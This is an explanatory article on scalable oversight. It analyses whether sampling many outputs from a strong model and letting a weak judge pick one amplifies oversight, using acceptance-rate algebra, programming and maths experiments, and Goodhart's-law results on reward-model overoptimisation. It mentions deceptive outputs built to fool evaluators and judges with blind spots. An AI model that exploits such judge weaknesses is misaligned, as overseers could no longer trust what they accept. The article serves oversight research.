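# Whether sampling and search against weak judges can amplify oversight

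## The proposal: let a weak judge choose among a stronger model's outputs

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising an AI system that is better at a task than the people or weaker models who check its work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes the usual definition, from Samuel Bowman and colleagues, in which the supervised systems "potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task". The problem matters because common training methods rely on human judgement. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) warns that this feedback may become unreliable once a model surpasses its raters.

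Amplified oversight is a near-synonym that emphasizes the remedy, using AI to extend human judgement. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets the target that a person's feedback on an output should be as good as if that person understood all the system's reasons for producing it and had unlimited time to reflect.

One proposal for getting closer to that target is selection, in which the strong model attempts the same task many times and a weak judge picks one of the attempts. The judge never has to do the task. If it can pick well, using more computation to generate attempts lets it oversee work that it could not have produced.

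### How selection works

Suppose a person who could not prove a theorem asks a strong model for 20 separate proofs of it. The model is the generator, the person is the judge, and each proof is a candidate. (The judge, which many papers call a "verifier", can also be a smaller model or an automatic test.) The judge can choose in two ways. In best-of-N, the judge scores all N candidates, here 20, and keeps the one with the highest score. In rejection sampling, the judge reads candidates one at a time and stops at the first that meets a set standard. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *ROC-n-reroll* that best-of-N uses a known amount of compute and runs easily in parallel, while the compute needed for rejection sampling depends on how strict the judge is. Raising N or tightening the standard increases selection pressure, meaning how strongly the procedure optimises for the judge's score.

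The table lists five quantities that describe this process. The figures in the last column hold if each proof independently has a one-in-ten chance of being correct and the judge only accepts or rejects each one.

| Quantity | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Base accuracy (p) | Chance that a single candidate is correct | 10% |
| Coverage | Chance that at least one of N candidates is correct, 1 − (1 − p)^N | 88% for N = 20 |
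| True acceptance rate (T) | Share of correct candidates the judge accepts | 80% (assumed) |
| False acceptance rate (F) | Share of wrong candidates the judge accepts | 20% (assumed) |
| Precision | Share of accepted candidates that are correct | 31% |

Out of 100 proofs, 10 are correct and 90 are wrong. The judge accepts 8 of the correct ones and 18 of the wrong ones, so its precision is 8 out of 26, or 31 percent. Coverage depends only on the generator, while T and F depend on both the generator and the judge, because a judge who spots one model's mistakes may miss another's.

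### What extra samples supply

The simplest argument for selection is that coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct candidate, rises with the number of candidates, often by a lot. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) sampled language models up to 10,000 times per problem. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9 percent with one attempt per bug and 56 percent with 250. The best single-attempt system of the time fixed 43 percent. Each project's own test suite served as the judge.

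On competition mathematics, where no such test exists, Brown and colleagues raised the coverage of the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 82.9 percent at 100 samples to 98.44 percent at 10,000. When they selected answers by majority vote or with a learned scoring model, the largest improvement in accuracy over the same range was from 40.50 to 41.41 percent. Some of the coverage may be luck, since it counts correct final answers however the model reached them. Even so, the samples contained many correct answers that these methods failed to select.

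Repeated attempts are also unusually easy to get from an AI system because, unlike a human contractor, it can be reset. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) points out that the overseer controls the model's execution, and so can return it to an earlier state and run it again with no memory of the previous run.

Selection also leaves the generator unchanged. In *Weak-to-Strong Search*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024) steered large models without retraining them, using pairs of small models, one with preference training and one without. The score for a piece of text was the difference between the probabilities the two small models assigned to it. On an instruction-following benchmark, this raised Llama-3-70B-Instruct's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 34.4 to 37.9 percent, although the small models themselves won only about 10 percent of the time. The gain is modest, and a win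 rate measures which answer an evaluator prefers, which may not be the correct one. Still, the same small pair can guide many large models, including those whose weights a developer can't access.

### From approval-directed agents to learned judges

Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, an essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, describes an early form of the idea. In the essay, an agent, Arthur, estimates how highly his overseer, Hugh, would rate each possible action if Hugh considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. This is best-of-N applied to every available action, except that Arthur uses a prediction of the judge's score instead of the score itself.

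Christiano acknowledges that the weaker of the two limits the quality of the decisions. An approval-directed chess player makes the moves that Hugh thinks are good, which may not be the moves that win. Christiano proposes strengthening Hugh. Because the rating is hypothetical, Hugh can take far longer over it than any real supervisor could, call on assistants and computers, or rate the small steps in Arthur's reasoning rather than only the final move. Arthur can also help build a better overseer for its own successor. A companion essay, Arbital's *Concrete approval-directed agents*, adds that the system must be nearly as good at explaining its actions as at choosing them, and that the explanations must be rigorous enough to separate correct actions from incorrect ones.

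Selection with learned judges developed separately, as a way to get more correct answers. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) had a model write 100 solutions to each of many school mathematics problems, and trained a second model to predict which were correct. Keeping the top-ranked solution improved results about as much as making the generator 30 times larger. A large generator with a small judge did much better than a small generator with a large judge. That is encouraging for oversight, but Cobbe and colleagues suggest a less encouraging explanation, which is that the judge may often rely on coarse heuristics instead of checking the solution thoroughly.

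Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) combined the two lines of work in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*. To study how people could supervise work too hard for them to check, they trained judges only on easy problems and had the judges rank solutions to hard ones. In mathematics, a judge with 7 billion parameters improved the results of a generator with 34 billion. In programming, they trained both the generator and the judge only on introductory exercises. On a test set made up mostly of harder problems, the larger generator fully solved 6.2 percent with one candidate and 13.0 percent when the judge chose among 16. The judge and generator were the same size here, so the judge was weak only in what its training had covered.

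Both Christiano and Sun and colleagues therefore propose selection as a form of oversight. Cobbe and colleagues, Brown and colleagues, and Dorner and colleagues study it as a way to raise accuracy or cut cost. Zhou and colleagues do some of each, presenting their method both as a substitute for retraining that takes less compute and as a case of weak guidance improving a strong model. Selection for performance is already used in practice. Dorner and colleagues report that Anthropic used best-of-N in a "high compute" mode of Claude 4 and that DeepMind's AlphaCode filtered its programs with test cases. By contrast, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* finds no documented case of a frontier laboratory using a scalable oversight protocol in production.

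### Whether judging is easier than doing

The proposal depends on the judge being able to recognise good outputs that it could not produce itself. Jan Leike made the fullest case for this while at OpenAI, in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. Leike wanted AI systems to do much of alignment research while people evaluated the results, and argued that evaluation is easier than generation in many fields.

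The formal version comes from computer science. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and most computer scientists believe that it includes problems no computer can solve quickly. Leike adds everyday cases: spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, buyers can compare phones they could not build, and employers can judge work in far less time than it takes to do. Leike's research example is peer review at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. Leike estimates that a paper takes at least 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review. Separate committees still agree on 77 percent of accept-or-reject decisions.

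The peer-review figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because two committees that each rejected three papers in four at random would agree about 62 percent of the time. Agreement also measures only consistency, since two committees can make the same mistake. Leike's later post, *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, gives a more direct measurement. In OpenAI's experiments with InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, the gap between what ordinary contract workers could demonstrate and what they could evaluate was equivalent to roughly a 100-fold to 1,000-fold increase in training computation. That gap is large, but it was measured with one group of workers on one set of everyday requests.

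Leike also lists exceptions. Signing your own name is easier than telling whether a signature is genuine. Nutritional supplements are often of poor quality because buyers cannot test them. An output built to deceive may be much harder to evaluate than an honest one. A reviewer who is afraid to run suspect code might find it easier to rewrite the code than to find the flaw.

Commenters on the forum LessWrong debated at length, under Leike's *A minimal viable product for alignment*, whether alignment research is one of the exceptions. One argued that evaluation is easy only in fields with robust formal concepts, such as mathematics and physics, and that alignment has none yet. Another replied that even those concepts are easier to recognise than to invent. A third gave the example of the encryption standard AES, arguing that designing it may have taken a tenth of the effort that went into learning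 what a good cipher looks like, and that nobody has yet proved it secure. On this view, judging looks easy only because earlier generations did the work of learning how to judge. The disagreement is over whether researchers in a field have already learned to recognise good work, and that varies from task to task.

One participant in the same exchange argued that a judge must rarely accept bad proposals (a low F) but may reject many good ones (a low T), since spending more on computation will supply others. The participant thought it unlikely that unaided people could meet this standard for alignment proposals, and was more hopeful about people with AI assistance.

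### How selection differs from training on weak labels

A related approach trains the strong model instead of selecting among its outputs. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues also expect that people will be able to supervise superhuman models only weakly. They train a strong model on a weaker model's labels in the hope that it will learn the intended task without copying the labels' errors. The common measure is the share of the performance gap recovered, where 0 means that the strong model ends up no better than its teacher and 1 means that it reaches the best performance it is capable of.

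When a judge selects among outputs, it examines the actual output before anyone uses it, and the result can be no better than the best candidate. Training on weak labels has no such ceiling, but on tasks too hard for the teacher it relies on generalisation that nobody can check. Leike calls this a "leap of faith" in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, and adds that a superhuman model should be able to tell when its overseers are taking one. A developer could combine the two approaches by training a strong judge on weak labels and having it select among the outputs. Leike notes that his team had not studied how robust such a judge would be when another model optimises against it.

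### Three uses

The harm from a wrong acceptance depends on what the judge is choosing. In the most familiar case, the judge picks the reply to a user's question from the generator's candidates. A mistake here spoils one answer, and the user may have other ways to notice it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) distinguishes this kind of decision, made when a system is in use, from oversight that produces training signals.

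Developers also use judges to select training data. They sample many outputs, keep those the judge accepts, and train a model on them, a practice that Dorner and colleagues describe as routine. Rejecting good outputs does little harm if enough remain for training. A consistent error in the judge's choices does more harm, because the model can learn it in training and repeat it on tasks that no judge examines.

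The most ambitious use of a weak judge is to choose among research outputs such as proposals, experiments and findings. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 that ran their own experiments on weak-to-strong training. Anthropic concluded that many cheap attempts might make up for poor research intuition, which would make evaluating ideas the bottleneck instead of generating them. That project had a numerical score to improve, which most research lacks. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that human feedback is an unreliable training signal for research tasks without a clear measure of success. Errors in alignment research can also affect the next generation of AI systems, because the research informs how developers build them.

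### The worry, and four tests

Critics reply that selecting from more candidates also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake, so the top-scoring candidate may be the one the judge overrates most. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less accurate once someone optimises for it. It could make selecting from many candidates worse than not selecting at all.

Whether selection amplifies oversight in a given case is then a matter of four tests.

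1. The single-draw test: does the chosen output beat one taken at random from the generator? In the proofs example, rejection sampling passes, with 31 percent correct against 10. A tie would mean that the extra computation bought nothing.
2. The own-attempt test: does the chosen output beat what the judge would have produced alone? Otherwise the judge has gained nothing from the stronger model. The small models of Zhou and colleagues pass both this test and the single-draw test on their benchmark.
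3. The reliance test: can someone act on an accepted output without checking it again? Here the proofs example fails. Selection has tripled the chance of a correct proof, and 69 of every 100 accepted proofs are still wrong.
4. The durability test: do the other results last as the generator improves and the judge stays the same? A better generator makes fewer mistakes, but those that remain may be harder to see, which would raise F. Cobbe and colleagues found that enlarging the generator improved the final answers more than enlarging the judge did. Their measure was the accuracy of the chosen solution, and that can rise even while the judge contributes less to it.

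## When wrong acceptances make more sampling useless or harmful

The simplest kind of judge only accepts or rejects each candidate, as a set of software tests does, or a person who marks each proof right or wrong. For such a judge, we can use simple algebra to calculate exactly what each extra candidate adds. More sampling can stop raising the chance of a correct answer, and where a wrong answer does more harm than no answer, it can lower the value of the whole procedure.

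### The chance of ending with a correct answer

Suppose a developer uses rejection sampling with a cap of N draws. If the judge rejects all N candidates, the procedure returns nothing. Two probabilities describe a single draw:

- the candidate is correct and the judge accepts it: a = Tp
- the judge accepts the candidate, correct or not: s = Tp + F(1 − p)

The procedure succeeds at draw k if the judge rejects the first k − 1 candidates, which has probability (1 − s)^(k−1), and then accepts a correct one, which has probability a. Adding these chances for draws 1 to N gives a geometric series:

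success after N draws = a + a(1 − s) + … + a(1 − s)^(N−1) = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves the same formula for a slightly different procedure, in which the judge marks all N candidates and the system picks at random among the accepted ones. The two are equivalent because taking the first accepted candidate from a shuffled list is a random pick among the accepted ones. Stopping at the first acceptance can take fewer draws, however. Dorner and colleagues show that it takes 1/s draws on average when N has no cap. On programming-contest problems, Iyengar found that stopping early succeeded about as often as using the full budget, while using 5 to 25 percent less.

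The factor 1 − (1 − s)^N is the chance that the judge accepts at least one sample, and it rises towards 1 as N grows. The factor a/s is the precision, which does not depend on N. Success therefore levels off at the precision. In the earlier theorem example, where p is 10 percent, T is 80 percent and F is 20 percent, it levels off quickly.

| Draws (N) | Coverage | Chance of returning a correct proof |
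|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 8% |
| 2 | 19% | 14% |
| 5 | 41% | 24% |
| 10 | 65% | 29% |
| 20 | 88% | 31% |
| No limit | 100% | 31% |

After 20 draws the generator has almost certainly written a correct proof, but the procedure usually returns a wrong one that the judge accepted first. The top row shows a smaller loss. With one draw, the chance of returning a correct proof falls from 10 percent without the judge to 8 percent with it, because the judge rejects some correct proofs and there is no second attempt to replace them. Iyengar measured this effect for an AI agent that repairs software. With one attempt per bug, discarding the repairs that a language-model judge scored below 0.5 cut the share of bugs fixed from 32.5 to 25.1 percent.

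Trials with few draws can hide the limit that wrong acceptances place on success. Suppose each candidate has a 1 percent chance of being correct, and two judges each accept 90 percent of correct candidates. One judge never accepts a wrong candidate, and the other accepts 1 percent of them. After 10 draws, their success rates are 8.6 and 8.3 percent, a difference few experiments could detect. With unlimited draws, the rates are 100 and 48 percent.

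The formula assumes that, for a given task, candidates are independent. Iyengar warns that duplicate or near-duplicate answers may violate this assumption, especially when N is large. The formula also requires the values of T and F for the specific task, and averages over many tasks can mislead, as a later example shows.

### The ratio of T to F sets the limit

The limit is easier to see in odds. Before judging, the odds that a candidate is correct are p to 1 − p, and the judge's acceptance multiplies them by T/F:

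odds that an accepted candidate is correct = (T/F) × p/(1 − p)

In the theorem example, the judge's acceptance raises the odds that a proof is correct from 1:9 to 4:9, which is a probability of 31 percent. Only a better generator or a higher T/F (the rate at which the judge accepts correct proofs divided by the rate at which it accepts wrong ones) can raise this probability.

If the judge accepts correct and incorrect candidates at the same rate (T = F), accepted candidates are correct exactly as often as random ones, as Dorner and colleagues note. If T is below F, accepted candidates are worse than random ones. Sampling against this judge therefore beats a single draw only if T exceeds F and the number of samples, N, is large enough to make up for the correct candidates the judge rejects.

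Passing the reliance test is much harder. For accepted answers to be right 90 percent of the time, T must be 81 times F if the generator is right 10 percent of the time, and 891 times F if it is right 1 percent of the time. Oversight may not need ratios this high, because p measures the generator's ability, and the generator can be right most of the time on a task far beyond the judge. With p at 90 percent, a ratio of 11 is enough for 99 percent precision.

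Measured ratios of a judge's acceptance rate for correct answers to its rate for wrong ones are often low. Iyengar examined a judge that used one of eight language models, picked at random for each call. On competition mathematics, it accepted 93.1 percent of correct answers and 50.7 percent of wrong ones, a ratio of 1.8. If an answer had a 10 percent chance of being correct, acceptance by a judge with that ratio would raise the chance to only 17 percent.

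In *Give Up to Get More*, Bae (2026) tested learned scoring models as accept-or-reject judges on hard problems, defined as those that the generator, Llama-3.1-8B, solved less than 30 percent of the time. Bae set each judge's threshold so that it accepted about 5 percent of wrong answers, and allowed an average of two attempts per problem. The math problems came from the MATH500 benchmark and the graduate-level science questions from GPQA. The last column is calculated from Bae's counts of right and wrong acceptances.

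| Judge and problems | Average p | T | T/F | Accepted answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen PRM, mathematics | 13% | 54% | 11 | 64% |
| InternLM2 Reward, mathematics | 13% | 7% | 1.4 | 20% |
| ArmorRM, science | 12% | 5% | 1.0 | 11% |
| Qwen PRM, science | 12% | 3% | 0.6 | 9% |

The same Qwen model is a useful judge of the mathematics problems but a harmful one on the science problems, where the answers it accepted were correct less often than the generator's average answer. The ratio T/F therefore depends on both the judge and the kind of task, and a good ratio in one field is no evidence of a good ratio in another. Bae deliberately chose hard problems, so these figures are weak evidence about ordinary ones. However, developers would most want many attempts on hard problems.

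### What extra draws can buy

Since the limit depends on the ratio of the two acceptance rates, a judge can reject most correct proofs and still be good. A judge that accepts only 8 percent of correct proofs and 0.2 percent of wrong ones has a ratio of 40, compared with 4 for the judge in the theorem example. As a result, 82 percent of the proofs it accepts are correct, up from 31 percent. But it requires more computation, because it needs 102 draws on average to accept one proof, while the more lenient judge needs about four.

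This is the strongest case for spending computation on sampling. Extra draws make a strict standard practical, although they do not improve a fixed judge's precision. This also supports the argument from the LessWrong exchange that a judge of alignment proposals may reject many good ones as long as it rarely accepts bad ones.

However, tightening the standard does not reliably raise the ratio. When Bae tightened the Qwen judge on mathematics from 5 to 1 percent false acceptances, its ratio rose from about 11 to 15, while T fell from 54 to 15 percent. For the InternLM2 judge, the ratio barely rose, from 1.4 to about 1.7, and T fell to 2 percent, meaning that it rejected almost every correct answer.

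Nor can a developer predict from lenient settings how a strict one will perform. Dorner and colleagues prove that accuracy at low computation, where the judge accepts most candidates, is compatible with almost any accuracy at high computation. Accuracy under lenient standards depends on how the judge treats the candidates it likes least, and accuracy under strict standards depends on the few it likes most. On one school mathematics question, two judges improved the results of the generator Qwen3-1.7B equally at first and then diverged widely as the standard rose. (The same difficulty affects a judge that ranks candidates by score, which the next section covers.)

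### When a wrong answer is worse than none

So far, a wrong answer has counted the same as no answer. By that measure, if the judge's T and F are fixed, the chance of success only rises or levels off with more draws. But an undetected error in a proof or a safety analysis can do more damage than having no proof or analysis. Suppose a correct answer is worth B, a wrong one is worth −C, and no answer is worth zero.

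The chance of returning a wrong answer follows from the same series, with F(1 − p) in place of Tp. The expected value of N draws on one task is then:

value = (TpB − F(1 − p)C) / s × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

Only the last factor contains N, and it is always positive and growing. The sign of the value therefore depends entirely on the bracket, and sampling pays on a task only if

TpB > F(1 − p)C

Equivalently, the precision must exceed C/(B + C). If B equals C, accepted answers must be right more than half the time. If a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a right one does good, they must be right more than 80 percent of the time.

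On a single task, then, there is no ideal number of draws in the middle. If the condition holds, each further draw adds value, though less and less of it. If it fails, each further draw loses value, and the best choice is not to start. (This leaves out the cost of the computation itself, which would stop a sensible developer at some point even on a good task.)

### How a mixture of tasks creates a best N

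In practice, a developer usually sets one N for many tasks without knowing which of them the generator can do, and a finite N can then be best. Suppose T is 90 percent, F is 10 percent, and B and C are both 1. Sampling then helps on any task where p is above 10 percent. Suppose also that the developer has one easy task with p of 60 percent and one hard task with p of 2 percent. The values in the table are rounded separately, so the rows may not add up exactly.

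| Draws allowed (N) | Value from easy task | Value from hard task | Total | Wrong share of acceptances made at draw N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | −0.08 | 0.42 | 20% |
| 2 | 0.71 | −0.15 | 0.56 | 30% |
| 3 | 0.80 | −0.21 | 0.58 | 43% |
| 4 | 0.84 | −0.27 | 0.57 | 57% |
| 10 | 0.86 | −0.49 | 0.37 | 84% |
| No limit | 0.86 | −0.69 | 0.17 | 84% |

The total peaks at three draws and then falls. The judge is equally accurate at every draw, but more of the tasks still unanswered are hard ones. At each draw, the judge accepts an answer on the easy task 58 percent of the time, so that task is usually finished after one or two draws. The hard task usually takes longer because the judge correctly rejects most of the generator's answers. At the first draw, one acceptance in six comes from the hard task. By the fourth, two in three do, and most acceptances on the hard task are wrong. The best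 N is the last draw at which an acceptance is still more likely to be right than wrong, which is the condition C/(B + C) applied to the mix of tasks.

Even unlimited sampling with the judge does better here than using no judge. Accepting the first candidate on both tasks would yield −0.76, because the answer to the hard task would nearly always be wrong. The judge helps mostly by leaving the hard task unanswered, and each extra sample gives it another chance to accept a wrong answer instead. A developer who knew which task was which could sample freely on the easy one and skip the hard one, which would yield 0.86.

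The example also shows how a pilot study can overstate the quality of the final answers. Someone who checked the acceptances from the first draw would find 80 percent of them correct. Once the judge has accepted an answer on both tasks, average accuracy is only 54 percent. T and F have not changed, but accuracy is lower because the hard task now contributes as many answers as the easy one.

The extreme case is a task that the generator can never do. Every acceptance is then wrong, and the chance of at least one in N draws is 1 − (1 − F)^N, which is 56 percent when F is 5 percent and N is 16. Such tasks can be common. In the data that Bae used, Pythia-1.4B failed to solve 64 percent of a set of mathematics problems in any of 10,000 samples per problem.

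Bae also simulated a remedy that used another model's record on the same problems to direct attempts towards the solvable ones. With a perfect judge and an average of 16 attempts per problem, this raised the share of problems that Pythia-1.4B solved by 11.1 percentage points over giving each unsolved problem a turn. The gain fell to 6.7 points with F at 2 percent and to 0.6 points at 5 percent, because false acceptances had already removed most of the hopeless problems from the queue, leaving few wasted attempts to redirect. Bae counted only solved problems and did not penalize wrong answers. If wrong answers were penalized, steering attempts away from hopeless problems could still be worthwhile at the higher error rate.

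### Evidence from programming tests

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured the same pattern with real models in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. Their judge was the small set of tests that comes with HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming tasks. They used a much larger set, HumanEval+, to check whether accepted programs were correct. For example, one task was to write a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. A faulty program that turned decimals into whole numbers passed the original tests because they contained no decimals.

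For each task, they generated 200 programs per model, shuffled the order 1,000 times, and recorded the average score from stopping at the first accepted program within N attempts. A correct program scored 1, returning no program scored 0, and the penalty for a wrong program was set at 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8. They subtracted nothing for computation.

When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a correct one, the best N was five or fewer for all four of the Llama and Code Llama models in the main comparison. Across all the settings tested, it was often under 10. When the penalty was high enough, the best N was zero, so it was better not to use the model at all. The explanation matches the two-task example. Tasks fell mostly into an easy group and a hard group, the models solved the easy ones within a few attempts, and later acceptances came from the hard ones.

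Stroebl and colleagues also fitted a simplified model with easy and hard tasks. For Llama-3.1-8B, 58 percent of tasks were easy, with p of 87 percent, and the rest were hard, with p of 13 percent. The tests accepted every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. By the condition above, attempts at hard tasks lose value once the loss from accepting a wrong program exceeds about 0.6 times the gain from a correct one. Under the value formula, the best N is three when this ratio of loss to gain is 0.7, two when it is 1 and one when it is 2. At a ratio of 10, even the first attempt loses value. Stroebl and colleagues likewise calculated that almost every model they studied had a best N of zero at that ratio.

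When errors did little harm, the best N was much higher for the Code Llama models and Cohere's Command models, because the share of accepted programs that were wrong grew slowly with N. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain why these models differed. Given the arithmetic above, they may need more attempts to solve their easier tasks, so later attempts still produce correct programs.

The study has other limits as a guide to oversight. The tasks are short, the judge is a fixed set of tests written by people, and the cost ratios are assumptions, since nobody measured what a hidden bug costs in a real application. Most of the effect also came from 70 of the 150 HumanEval tasks in the analysis, on which fewer than 90 percent of accepted programs were correct. Better tests for those tasks would therefore have removed much of the problem.

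### When no number of attempts is enough

The limit on precision also restricts how far sampling can replace ability. Stroebl and colleagues state that if a strong model's single attempt is correct more often than a weak model's accepted attempts, the weak model can never match it, however many attempts it makes. In the theorem example, a model that was right 35 percent of the time on one try would beat a model that reached 31 percent with unlimited judged attempts. For several of the models they tested, accepted attempts were correct less often than GPT-4o's single attempts.

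The same comparison determines whether the judge should do the task itself. It should if its own answers would be right more often than the candidates it accepts, because selection then can't help at any N. A judge much weaker than the generator will rarely do better alone on tasks the generator does well. It is more likely to do so on tasks where the generator often fails in ways the judge can't detect.

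Stroebl and colleagues found that a larger share of accepted programs were wrong when the model was weaker. They call this share the "false positive rate", but it is one minus the precision, which differs from F. The share can be large for a weak model simply because most of its attempts are wrong. F itself tends to be higher for stronger models, which a later section examines.

### Late acceptances are less trustworthy

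If late acceptances come mostly from hard tasks, the number of attempts an answer took is evidence about whether it is right. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this on mathematics problems in *Mining or Synthesis?*. They had Qwen3-8B generate up to eight solutions per problem, and an automatic judge accepted those whose final answer matched the reference. They sorted the problems by how many attempts it took to get both an accepted and a rejected solution. They drew 100 accepted solutions at random from each group and gave them to three mathematicians with doctorates, who did not know which group a solution came from.

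| Attempts needed | Accepted solutions the mathematicians judged wrong |
|---|---|
| 2 | 28% |
| 3–4 | 35% |
| 5–8 | 49% |

With 100 solutions per group, chance could explain the difference between the first two rows, but not the difference between the first and last. The groups leave out problems where the first two solutions were both accepted, which are probably the easiest, so the wrong share over all problems would likely be lower. Since every solution had already matched the reference answer, the mathematicians were presumably objecting mostly to the reasoning. Rao and colleagues describe many such solutions as lucky guesses, with a correct final answer that the steps do not support. These figures therefore exaggerate the problem for someone who needs only the final number, though the reasoning matters to anyone who means to rely on a proof or an analysis.

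Two language models that graded samples of 1,000 solutions per group found the same upward trend but far fewer errors. In the group that needed five to eight attempts, they marked 24 and 13 percent of the solutions wrong, while the mathematicians marked 49 percent wrong. A developer who checked a weak judge with another model would therefore have seen the trend but badly underestimated its size.

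Rao and colleagues also prove a simple version of the result. Suppose the judge accepts every correct solution, has the same F on every task, and has accepted exactly one solution in N attempts. A larger N suggests a lower p, which makes the accepted solution more likely to be wrong. A rough estimate treats 1/N as the true acceptance rate and subtracts what the judge's errors would produce. With F at 10 percent, an acceptance that took two attempts has an 11 percent chance of being wrong, and one that took five has a 44 percent chance. At ten attempts, the observed rate is no higher than the judge's errors alone would produce, so the acceptance is no evidence that the generator can do the task. A fuller calculation that allows for uncertainty about p gives less extreme results, but the chance of error still rises with every added attempt.

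An overseer who sees only the accepted answer doesn't know how many answers were rejected before it. Reporting that number would take almost no extra work, and would let the overseer treat an answer that passed on the first attempt differently from one that passed on the fortieth.

The effect also matters when developers use accepted outputs as training data, because a larger N brings in problems that the generator rarely solves. Rao and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer accepted solutions over rejected ones. Raising N from 2 to 16 increased the number of training pairs from 5,246 to 16,241, but the trained model's average score on five mathematics benchmarks fell from 21.7 to 20.7 percent. The model scored 17.9 percent before this training. Rao and colleagues attribute the drop to lucky guesses among the added solutions. Their analysis also offers a second explanation, that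 training on solutions the model would almost never write forces larger and less stable changes to it, even when every solution is correct. The comparison does not separate the two causes, but in either case the extra sampling took more compute and produced a slightly worse model.

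## Picking the top score: how much of the gain is judge error

Many learned judges give each candidate a score instead of a verdict. The accept-or-reject limit does not carry over directly to best-of-N with such a judge, because a candidate needs a much higher score to win among 1,000 than among 10. As N grows, the result depends more on how accurately the judge scores the few candidates it ranks highest.

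### Splitting the score into quality and error

Suppose each score is the sum of a candidate's true quality and the judge's error. If we measure quality in standard deviations from the generator's average, it has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Suppose also that the error is unrelated to quality and has a mean of 0 and a variance of v, and that both are normally distributed. Scores then have a variance of 1 + v.

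Let m be the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. The top score is m√(1 + v) on average. Since quality supplies one part in 1 + v of the variance, a candidate with score S has an expected quality of S/(1 + v), and the rest of its score is error. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove a general version of this identity. For the chosen candidate, it gives:

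true quality = m/√(1 + v)

judge's error = v × m/√(1 + v)

With 16 candidates, m is about 1.77. If v is 4, so that errors are twice as spread out as quality, the top score averages 3.95. Quality contributes 0.79 of this and judge error contributes 3.16, or four fifths of the apparent gain. The choice still passes the single-draw test, because its expected quality is 0.79 standard deviations above that of a random candidate. But the chosen candidate is a poor one to rely on, since it has about a one-in-five chance of being worse than the generator's average.

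A perfect judge would gain 1.77 from the same 16 candidates. The noisy judge would need about 15,000 candidates to match that, because m grows slowly, roughly as √(2 log N). For example, m is 3.24 for 1,000 candidates and 3.85 for 10,000.

Anyone who knows v can correct the overestimate by dividing the score by 1 + v, which is why *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this form of Goodhart's law as seemingly the easiest to beat. But the correction doesn't improve the choice, because dividing every score by the same number leaves the same candidate on top.

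Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study the case where error and quality are normally distributed and correlated. They show that expected quality keeps rising with the score as long as quality varies more than error does. With noisier judges, a strong enough negative correlation can make higher-scoring candidates worse on average, but even a trial with two candidates would then show the harm. They also prove that as the score threshold rises, the correlation between score and quality among candidates above it shrinks towards zero, even while their average quality rises. An auditor who looked only at top-scoring outputs could therefore find almost no correlation and wrongly conclude that the judge was useless.

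### Three outcomes as N grows

The normal case is favourable. The table compares the noisy judge above with two judges that score 999 candidates in 1,000 perfectly and give the remaining one an enormous score, which varies in size each time. The judge with random glitches overrates candidates of any quality, while the judge with a blind spot overrates only bad ones, with a quality of −2. The figures are the expected quality of the chosen candidate.

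| Candidates (N) | Noisy judge (v = 4) | Random glitches | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 16 | 0.79 | 1.74 | 1.71 |
| 100 | 1.12 | 2.27 | 2.08 |
| 1,000 | 1.45 | 1.19 | −0.07 |
| 10,000 | 1.72 | 0.00 | −2.00 |

The noisy judge looks by far the worst of the three with 100 candidates or fewer, but it is the only one worth using with 10,000. The chance that the pool contains an overrated candidate is 10 percent for N = 100, 63 percent for N = 1,000, and nearly 100 percent for N = 10,000. At that size and above, the random glitches make selection no better than a single draw, and the blind spot makes it much worse than a single draw.

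The noisy judge and the one with random glitches differ in the tail of their error distributions, meaning how quickly larger errors become rarer. The probability of larger errors falls at least exponentially in a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal, and more slowly than any exponential in a heavy-tailed one. When quality and error are both normal, a very high score most likely comes from a fair amount of each. When the error is heavy-tailed, a very high score more likely comes from a single extreme error, and the candidate's quality can be anything.

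In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove theorems for both cases. They model selection as keeping only the candidates whose score exceeds a threshold, then raise the threshold without limit. Both theorems assume that error and quality are independent.

- If the error's tail falls faster than any exponential (with a condition that rules out sudden jumps), and quality has no upper limit, the expected quality of the surviving candidates grows without limit.
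- If the error is heavy-tailed (in a slightly stricter sense than above) and its tail is sufficiently heavier than that of quality, expected quality returns to the generator's average.

Kwa and colleagues call the second result "catastrophic Goodhart", although it leaves the user no worse off than a random draw, apart from the wasted computation. Independent errors can't do more harm than that. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, a forum post with related proofs, argues that for any fixed error, passing the threshold requires quality above some level, and conditioning on higher quality can only raise the average. The same guarantee covers best-of-N, which is equivalent to picking at random above a randomly varying threshold.

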